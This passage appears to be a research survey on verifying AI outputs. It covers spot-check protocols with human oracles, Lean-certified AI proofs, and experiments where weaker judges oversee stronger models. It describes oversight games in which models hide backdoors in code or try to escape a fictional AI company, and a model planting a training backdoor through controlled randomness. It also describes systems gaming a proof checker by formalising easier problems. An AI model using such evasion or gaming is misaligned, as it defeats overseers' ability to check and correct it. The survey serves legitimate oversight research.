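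A relativizing result can also fail when a person serves as the oracle, because an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and a tired reviewer may not. The paper's rule is therefore most useful when the verifier knows nothing about how a person's answers relate to one another.

### When one answer decides the result

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (ROM stands for "random oracle model"), proved that no single-prover method can efficiently verify every computation that consults a random oracle. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if the method only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

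Suppose that a contract has 1,000 clauses and is sound only if a lawyer would approve all of them. The lawyer would reject clause 617, but the prover claims that the contract is sound and sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the lawyer approved that clause. The verifier can therefore discover the lie only by asking the lawyer about clause 617. If it asks about 60 clauses chosen at random, it has a 6 per cent chance of including that one, and it would have to ask about 950 to have a 95 per cent chance. In a debate, the opponent could name clause 617, and the judge would need to ask the lawyer only once.

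### Robust computations and spot checks

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are false. To support a false output, a prover has to give false answers to more than a fraction ε of the questions, and the verifier can look for them by checking randomly chosen answers.

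Suppose a system has to show that more than half of 1,000 customer-service replies were helpful. It lists a judgement for each reply, and the verifier requires at least 550 of them to be "helpful". If no more than 500 replies really were helpful, at least 50 of the listed judgements, or 5 per cent, are false. If the verifier has a person judge 60 replies drawn at random, the chance of missing every false judgement is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Ninety checks reduce this to 1 per cent, and 270 reduce it to one in a million. The same numbers of checks would be enough for a million replies.

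The margin of 50 makes this possible. If the verifier accepted a list with 501 helpful replies, a single false judgement could change the result. But the margin also prevents an honest system from proving a true majority of between 501 and 549 helpful replies.

### Holding the prover to its list

A verifier can easily count the votes in a list. For a more complicated computation, it also has to check that the listed answers lead to the claimed output, without repeating all the work. The fastest protocol for robust computations in the paper by Chen and colleagues uses a hash tree:

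1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every question and answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation asks these questions and, given these answers, produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs from the list.

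With ε at 5 per cent, the verifier asks 40 questions and has about a 13 per cent chance of missing every false answer. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance.

Two other protocols are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. They use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a long text at only a few places and rejects if the text is far from every valid one. The text is the list of questions and answers, and the prover supplies the entries the verifier asks to read. If all the questions depend only on the input, the prover cannot make up entries to suit the verifier, because the input determines each question and the oracle determines its answer. The verifier checks the answers with the oracle, and the prover gives a doubly efficient proof that the questions are correct.

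The prover has more freedom when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a reviewer might ask which clauses are unusual and then ask more about those. If some earlier answers may be false, many different lists of later questions are possible, and the prover could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier wants. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum for each level of questions at the start.

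Suppose one level has the entries 4, 7, 2 and 9, and the prover may have changed at most one of them. The level's checksum is the sum of the entries, 22, and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position, 4 + 14 + 6 + 36 = 60. Changing the third entry from 2 to 5 raises these sums by 3 and 9. No other single change has the same effect, because the first increase is the size of the change, and the second divided by the first gives its position. The checksum therefore fits only one of the lists that the prover could have made. If the prover may change up to k entries, 2k such numbers are enough. The verifier then works backwards from the last level to the first, whose questions depend only on the input.

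The table lists the resources required, omitting constant and most logarithmic factors. The computation has an input of length n, makes ℓ oracle queries in d levels, and has depth D, the length of its longest chain of steps. The statistically sound protocols accept a false output with probability at most 2^−σ.

| Protocol | Soundness | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
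| Robust, all questions depend only on the input | Statistical | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust, later questions depend on earlier answers | Statistical | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Computational | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | n | log n |

The term εℓD can be large. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε at 5 per cent, it is 5 million, so the verifier saves human judgements but little computing time. It can save computing time by using more human judgements, because a computation that tolerates 5 per cent of false answers also tolerates 0.01 per cent. Lowering ε to 0.01 per cent cuts εℓD to 10,000 but raises 1/ε from 20 to 10,000.

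### Oracles with a formula or a signature

The last row of the table covers computations that need not be robust, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point, has the prover reveal the value of each polynomial there, and asks the oracle whether the second value is the right answer to the first. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 20, a false set of answers agrees with the true one at no more than 20 million points. If there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a single question to the oracle is almost certain to expose the false set.

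Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone the verifier trusts must calculate the extension. A person cannot answer at a random point, because the point usually doesn't correspond to a meaningful question. Chen and colleagues see this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

An oracle can also sign its answers, so that anyone can check who gave them. The prover then couldn't falsely claim that the lawyer approved clause 617 without forging the lawyer's signature. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) and *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) independently show that a prover can give a short proof that signed answers lead to its output. The verifier doesn't have to query the oracle, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. However, the proofs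 rely on cryptographic assumptions, and somebody has to make and sign every judgement the computation uses, which means all 1,000 for the contract. With spot checks, an AI system can predict what the lawyer would say, and the lawyer only has to judge the sampled clauses.

Signatures also help when the data are confidential. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an employer who needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights but should not see the medical records. A spot check could reveal part of a record. They proved that with an ordinary oracle, no protocol can keep the data secret for every computation, but that one can if the oracle signs its answers.

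Goldwasser and Kalai also turned spot checks into a written proof, which the prover produces without any questions from the verifier. A secret key determines which answers the verifier will check. They proved that the key cannot simply be made public. If the public information is short, and the checking procedure asks few questions and uses no randomness, a prover can sometimes forge a proof, even for a simple majority vote.

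### Returning a model to a saved state

Guan and colleagues' rewindable proofs keep the prover model from changing its list between requests, without a checksum or a hash tree. The verifier saves the model's state once the model has worked out its proof. For each entry it wants to read, the verifier restores that state and asks for that entry alone. The restored state contains no record of the other requests, so the model's reply about entry 12 doesn't depend on them. The saved state therefore fixes the reply for every entry, even if the full list is never written out.

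This works against a model with unlimited computing power, as long as the saved state includes whatever determines the model's random choices. After studying the computation once, the verifier needs time proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. It queries the oracle about 1/ε times, and the term εℓD disappears.

The guarantee fails if the model can use storage that the verifier does not restore. A model that could write to a file could note each request and read its notes after the next restore. Even a clock might be enough, because in the network-colouring proof a model that could tell the verifier's first request from its second could always answer red and then green. The method therefore suits an evaluator who runs the model on an isolated machine, but not a customer who reaches the model over the internet, nor an agent with tools that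 keep records.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small neural network that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation ran this network on many random sets of six pixels from one image, and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the guesses agreed. The number of sets ranged from 2⁸ to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). Across this range, the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false output. The number of queries hardly changed because ε stayed close to 31 per cent, and 0.69⁷⁶ is below one in a trillion.

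At the largest size, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 16 for direct computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. The researchers used only images for which ε was at least 1/8 in the smallest version. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many sets itself. The experiment therefore measures how much computation the protocol takes on a task that does not need it.

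In a second test, Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, a state-of-the-art cryptographic proof system, to use rewinding. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's at proving many calculations of a hash function, with no oracle involved. It saved time by not building a hash tree and by leaving parts of the proof unfinished until the verifier requested them. Some of the gain came from a lower security setting, which rewinding allows because the model gets only one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, whereas Flock has to withstand a forger who can test attempts in private.

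### Verifiers who make mistakes

Chen and colleagues define correctness by the human's answers, so the person cannot be wrong. The September 2026 paper *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead makes the person a verifier who can make mistakes. The person checks one detail at a time, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough checks pass. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes the person more likely to reject a true claim by mistake.

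In the example with 60 spot checks, mistakes affect honest systems more than dishonest ones. If an honest system and the person disagree on 1 per cent of questions, whichever of them is wrong, the system passes all 60 checks only 55 per cent of the time. But if the person overlooks one false answer in ten, a dishonest system's chance of passing rises only from 4.6 to 6.3 per cent.

A verifier that tolerates a few disagreements is less likely to fail an honest system. With 400 checks and up to ten disagreements allowed, a system that disagrees with the person on 1 per cent of answers has about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, while a system that gives 5 per cent false answers has just under a 1 per cent chance of passing. But 400 judgements are much more work than 60, and a person who spreads the same effort over more checks may do each one less carefully.

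*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models this trade-off with assumed figures for how demanding each check is. In its example of checking a matrix multiplication, five small random checks keep both kinds of error within their targets, while multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort does not. The paper's simulations used a language model as the verifier, so they do not show how often people make mistakes.

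### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a few of their answers would not mean much. This is reasonable for tasks that measure an average, such as checking whether most replies were helpful or whether at least 90 per cent of labels are accurate. But a single clause can make a contract ruinous and a single flaw can make a program insecure, however unreliable their checkers are.

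The examples that motivate this research are not clearly robust either. Chen and colleagues begin with a contract in which every passage must be correct. Guan and colleagues consider a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. One email could settle that question. If the model reports a violation, it can point to the email and a person need judge only that, but if it reports none, a person might have to read everything.

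Changing the question can make evaluation easier. For example, a developer training a model to draft contracts could reward it for the share of acceptable clauses, which spot checks can estimate. But a client about to sign one of those contracts still needs to know whether it contains a ruinous clause, which spot checks could miss.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it does not make the contract review robust. With five lawyers for each of the 1,000 clauses, a prover can hide a bad clause by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers. That is 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent with one lawyer per clause. A method for making every computation robust would contradict the impossibility theorem of Barbara and colleagues, so any successful method has to use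 something specific about the task or the people.

Debate can expose one bad clause in a contract if the opponent can find it. When the opponent cannot search the whole argument, prover–estimator debate needs the argument to be stable, a condition similar to robustness. The assumptions of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) include stability and human answers reliable enough for debate to reward the correct side.

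Nobody has yet surveyed which real oversight tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open question. They also leave open how to check tasks that nobody knows how to carry out. Their verifier cannot perform the computation but has a full description of it, including every point where it uses human judgement. For a task such as judging whether a new research plan is promising, people may not agree on what that description should be.

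## Machine-checked mathematical proofs

Mathematicians can usually agree on exactly what a claim means and what would count as a proof of it. A program called a proof assistant can then check the proof, even if a far more powerful system found it. AI companies used the proof assistant Lean to check their largest mathematical results of 2026.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user first writes the claim in a formal language. Here is the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even:

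```
theorem even_add (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = a + a) (hn : n = b + b) :
    m + n = (a + b) + (a + b) := by omega
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It takes four natural numbers, assumes that m is twice a and n is twice b, and concludes that m + n is twice the sum a + b. The rest is the proof, which only calls omega, a program that searches for proofs of simple arithmetic facts. Omega writes out a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. If a bug in omega produced a false step, the kernel would reject it. An AI system can replace omega, and the user then has to trust the kernel but not the AI.

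The kernel treats proofs as programs. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) credits this link to Curry and Howard. A proof that 10 is even is the number 5 together with a proof that 10 = 5 + 5. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is a program that takes two such pairs and returns a third. Given the pairs for 10 and 6, it returns 8 and a proof that 16 = 8 + 8. The kernel checks this program's type (the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns) rather than testing it on examples, so one check covers all even numbers.

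A computer can check a formal proof by going through it once, but no known method finds proofs quickly for every statement. Even a short proof can be slow to check if a single step requires a long calculation, so an evaluator can set a time limit and reject any proof that exceeds it. If the kernel works correctly and the axioms don't contradict each other, more computing power doesn't help a system forge a proof. The check also doesn't rely on randomness or on assumptions that certain problems are hard to compute. It can't verify every true statement, because some have no proof short enough to write down and, as Gödel showed, some can't be proved from the axioms.

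### The AI proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI's model proved that under a smooth outside force they can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which would have taken a single agent up to a century. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that this cost millions of dollars. OpenAI certified the proof in Lean, which, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, "all but guarantees its correctness". Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, would accept the same file regardless of how much computation was used to find it.

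Other results took much less computation. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten results cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which afterwards formalised each argument. The record of that work gives its duration as one week, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

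In October OpenAI released 372 more results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined them four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The company's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed on 26 October. *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by a language model, gives the dates of the refutation's discovery and formalisation.

| Result | Computation used to find it | Check in Lean |
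|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Yes |
| Ten advances | About $2,000 of tokens in total | Yes, for all ten |
| 372 results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each | Complete for 42% |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Found on 16 October | Formalised on 17 October, with a weaker bound |

Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had tried without finding a solution. This omission doesn't weaken a Lean proof as evidence for its theorem, because a false statement doesn't become provable however many times someone tries. It would matter a great deal in a test such as Micali's, which a forger can retry in private until an attempt passes. The number of failures also matters when judging the model's ability. Leech and colleagues report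 that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9 per cent, and that some of the results solve only special cases.

Experts need to check the 58 per cent of results that lack a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty when its model attempted ten research problems in ordinary mathematical prose, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness in such cases is "hard to establish without expert review".

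### Whether the formal statement means what people think

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so (a − b) + b = a is false when a is 3 and b is 5, even though it looks like ordinary algebra. Dividing by zero also gives 0. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the kernel will accept a proof of a theorem that applies to nothing.

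The formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem must require the outside force to stay smooth. If the force itself could become infinite, an infinite fluid speed would be unsurprising.

A formal refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis must define a computer, a step and an input, and a poor choice for any of these could make the theorem worthless. If the computer could multiply numbers of any length, or combine them bit by bit, in a single step, it could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, because each step could involve an enormous amount of work. If the input had to list all 2ⁿ settings of the switches, exhaustive search would take polynomial time in the length of the input. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's formal statement concerns a tape machine that reads formulas in a fixed standard encoding. Reviewers have to confirm that these definitions match the ordinary ones.

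The formal theorem is also weaker than the paper's. Leaving out constants, the exponent in the Lean theorem is n (log log n)² / √(log n), while the paper's has log log n without the square. Both exponents eventually fall below cn for every positive c, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. But if the hidden constants were 1 and the logarithms base 2, the paper's bound would beat exhaustive search above 65,536 switches, and the Lean bound only above 2^65,536. The paper's bound relies on its written argument, which Lean has not checked in full.

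Stefan Szeider expected the result to hold up but told reporters that people still had to confirm what the formal statement meant, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). He checked this in the note that also gives the point at which the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search, and concluded that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. He could do this the day after the announcement, without judging the proof, because a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the 372 earlier results matched the original problems.

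An evaluator is in the strongest position if it writes the formal statement before the AI system starts work, but often the system writes both the statement and the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them into a formal language, is changing mathematics. A system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof may learn to translate hard problems into easier ones, and Lean's kernel would accept the proofs of those easier problems. The system's own assurance that its translation is faithful would be poor evidence.

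### Whether the checker can be trusted

A Lean file can contain a placeholder that skips a step, or a new axiom that assumes the conclusion. An evaluator can catch both by having Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Most ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms.

A bug in the kernel is harder to rule out. The developers of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, keep a public list of its critical bugs, including some that allowed proofs of false statements. Mathematicians who write honest proofs seldom run into such bugs. A powerful AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find one, because the rules of logic are sound against unlimited computing power but the code that applies them may not be. An evaluator can reduce this risk by checking the proof with several kernels written by different people, since a false proof would then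 have to get past all of them.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Lean checked the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within a day, but people will need much longer to understand it. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to organise an outside review, and Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. 许 reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo described the first version they received as completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the public release. They plan to produce a proof that people can read in full, and to hold one meeting online by the end of 2026 and another in person in 2027. Hermes quotes their open letter: "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim."

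Williams considered parts of the proof routine but thought two or three looked alien, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ лабораторії Frontier стверджують, що їхні моделі спростували гіпотезу експоненціального часу*. Fortnow recommends in Computational Complexity starting with one of the simpler proofs that followed, by Ryan O'Donnell, who gave up the best bound to make the argument easier to follow. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof but already thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false.

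When two provers who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially. An OpenAI model, starting from Yuen's paper, has now proved that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct because it has a Lean formalisation, but expects to need some time to digest it.

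People can sometimes shorten an AI proof considerably once they understand it. Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. After an OpenAI model found a counterexample, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, wrote a condensed version of the proof and checked it themselves. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* presents and discusses this version in about four pages and traces its crucial ideas to earlier human work. Another ten pages contain the mathematicians' individual reflections.

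Kernel acceptance of a proof and a human check of the statement are enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but building on the theorem requires knowing why it is true. Clément Canonne of the University of Sydney said of the results that had depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, "We have no idea why yet." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could use them for many new things. Aaronson adds that people could also leave that work to AI models. They would then depend on AI to choose the questions as well as answer them, and Lean cannot check whether a question is worth asking.

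In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work, as some evidence that they understand it.

### Which AI outputs can take this form

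If somebody has written a full specification of what a computer program should do, an AI system can also supply the program with a proof that it meets the specification. For a sorting program, the specification might require the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This specification still covers only the output, so a program that meets it could take a year to run or secretly send a copy of the data to a stranger.

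Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. The team that verified the operating system kernel seL4 in 2009 wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI systems that can formalise a research result in a day should greatly reduce that work, though people will still have to write, or at least read, the specifications.

Most questions about an AI system's behaviour have no such specification. To prove that an assistant never misleads its users, someone would first have to define "mislead" in terms of the numbers its neural network calculates, and describe what each user already believes.

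Some claims about a model's behaviour are exact but still very hard to prove. An example is the claim that no prompt of 1,000 tokens makes a certain model print a certain password. A single counterexample would disprove it, but a proof has to cover every possible prompt, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5000 of them. The proof would need some regularity in the network that rules out huge numbers of prompts at once, and training doesn't guarantee that one exists. Researchers have proved narrower claims about small networks, for example that slight changes to a particular image cannot change the label the network gives it.

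A developer could avoid analysing the model by adding a short program that blocks any output containing the password. It is easy to prove that this filter works, however complicated the model is. But the proof would still be valid if the model printed the password backwards.

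## Experiments with weaker judges and stronger models

Most AI output has no formal specification or machine-checked proof, so a person or a weaker model has to judge it. Researchers disagree about how much easier judging output is than producing it. Since 2022 they have tested how well weak judges do.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, probably including alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend). If so, people could leave much of that research to AI and concentrate on evaluating the results. Leike's examples include football fans, who can tell which team is ahead, and phone buyers, who can compare phones they could never build. His most detailed example is peer review at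 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet review committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. At 77 per cent agreement, two committees with the same acceptance rate would each still reject 46 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also does not show that either committee was right.

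Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) compares how much work different tasks take to solve and to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. A new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a teacher marking a competition problem.

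Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five conditions make training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with quality, and the checks rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. But a convenient check may cover only part of what people want. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. They could not tell whether it leaks passwords, so training a model on their verdicts would do nothing to prevent leaks.

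Leike also cites the widespread belief that P does not equal NP. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief implies nothing about other problems. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Paul Christiano, who helped to propose debate, replies that an evaluator can ask for a program that obviously stops and reject anything else. In the terms used for proof systems, this preserves soundness but gives up completeness, because the evaluator also rejects good programs that come without evidence. Wentworth worries that an adversary would look for programs that only seem to obviously stop.

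In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces his wider disagreement with Christiano to Christiano's apparent belief that checking is generally easy. A commenter who sides with Christiano replied that the claim is only that checking is easier than designing. Buyers may miss a refrigerator's flaws, but noticing them is still easier than designing a better refrigerator. But an evaluator of AI also needs checking to be feasible. If a problem takes a million years to solve and a thousand to check, checking is far easier than solving but still impossible in practice.

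The difficulty of evaluation depends partly on what the evaluator has to show. An evaluator can show that a program is insecure by finding one input that makes it leak data, but has to rule out every such input to prove it secure. Christiano expects AI systems to help by reporting flaws, because people can confirm a correct report even if they could not have found the flaw themselves. Debate relies on the same idea, which fails when nobody can locate the flaw, as with obfuscated arguments.

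Leike accepts that checking is sometimes harder than producing. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether an encrypted file contains one is very hard. A handwritten signature is also easier to write than to authenticate. During Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are hard to produce without the secret key but easy for anyone to verify. Changing the form of the evidence can therefore make checking easier, as mathematicians do when they write proofs in Lean.

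### When the system knows more than its overseer

Short evidence is useful only if someone who has it shares it. Christiano uses "informed oversight" to mean being able to find out everything a system knows about how good its proposed action is. Suppose an AI system has to produce an original picture, and its overseer cannot tell original work from a copy of something obscure. If the system copied, the source picture would prove it at once, but perhaps only the system knows where to look. Originality has no such short proof, because the overseer would have to compare the picture with every existing one.

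In another of Christiano's examples, an AI system defends a computer network. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and still not know which harmless-looking sequence will cause trouble.

One possible remedy is to reject any action the overseer does not understand. Christiano objects that an action may work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so this rule would sacrifice much of what makes a stronger system useful. The rule is also hard to apply, because any action may have consequences that the overseer does not understand.

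The theory of pseudorandomness supports Christiano's concern, because a generator's seed is short evidence that an overseer with limited computing power cannot find. A second AI system might recognise the copied picture if it had seen the original, but it might be no more useful than the overseer against a backdoor protected by cryptography if it lacked the secret key. Leike gives the related example of an AI system that writes code for training another model and plants a backdoor by controlling the random numbers. A reviewer unfamiliar with this trick would miss it.

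OpenAI researchers compared the flaws a model can recognise in its own answers with those it mentions when asked, to try to measure how much models leave out. Leike reports that this gap was surprisingly small in 2022, but did not shrink as models grew. In the same research, the models' criticisms helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they found unaided.

### Judges who cannot read the source text

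Early debate experiments often gave the judge less information than the debaters by asking about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) review earlier experiments on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions they were given. Michael and colleagues (2023) reported that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker models judge, and that making the debaters more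 persuasive improved the results.

Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Debaters had probably helped partly by quoting the relevant lines, which judges with the text could find on their own. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer without help.

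Comparing debate with consultancy can also overstate debate's advantage. Experimenters often make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, although a model free to choose might usually defend the right one.

A developer can also train the stronger model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained models to write solutions that a small verifier model could evaluate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, people with little time also found these solutions easier to check. Unlike the hand-written verifier for greatest common divisors, a trained verifier comes with no proof that it rejects every wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues add that this training aims at clear reasoning rather than true conclusions.

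### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from escaping oversight, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. A guard with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

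1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The researchers fitted lines relating general ratings to skill in each role, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher.

| Game | What the opponent does | Estimated success of oversight |
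|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters argue opposite answers before the guard, who is the judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | One player secretly eliminates the others, who try to identify it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent success rate shows almost no benefit from the judge's effort, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Elasky and colleagues cite debate as the most successful of the four games, but a guard who chose at random in the other three would almost never win.

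Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

The estimates in the table allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the last opponent is 800 points above the first guard in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that a guard is 400 points better at the game than an opponent of equal general ability. A single step then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With four steps, each guard wins 76 per cent of the time, so all four win 33 per cent of the time. A fifth step would slightly lower the overall success rate, because it adds another chance to fail. Without the guard's initial advantage, a single step succeeds only 1 per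 cent of the time, and adding steps lowers that further. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a mistake in one could affect the next.

### Judges who see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the same problem the debaters saw. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The consultancy version had no critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems with test cases and 120 puzzles with known solutions, so they could check every verdict.

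They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. If 70 per cent of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 70 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with simpler instructions |
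| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The small changes in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the critic helped the judge stop accepting wrong answers.

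These results bear on Leike's argument. Every debater was better at checking than at solving, with the debaters judging 76 to 91 per cent of answers correctly but solving only 60 to 74 per cent of problems. Part of that difference is misleading, since a debater that accepted every answer would be right about as often as it solves problems. The difference also did not predict where debate helped. Debate helped when the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, tending instead to summarise the critic's opinion.

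The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. In the three successful pairings, adding rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged. A developer who only wants to grade an answer may therefore do as well with one independent criticism as with a full debate. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the tasks all had definite answers.

### Debates judged by people and by models

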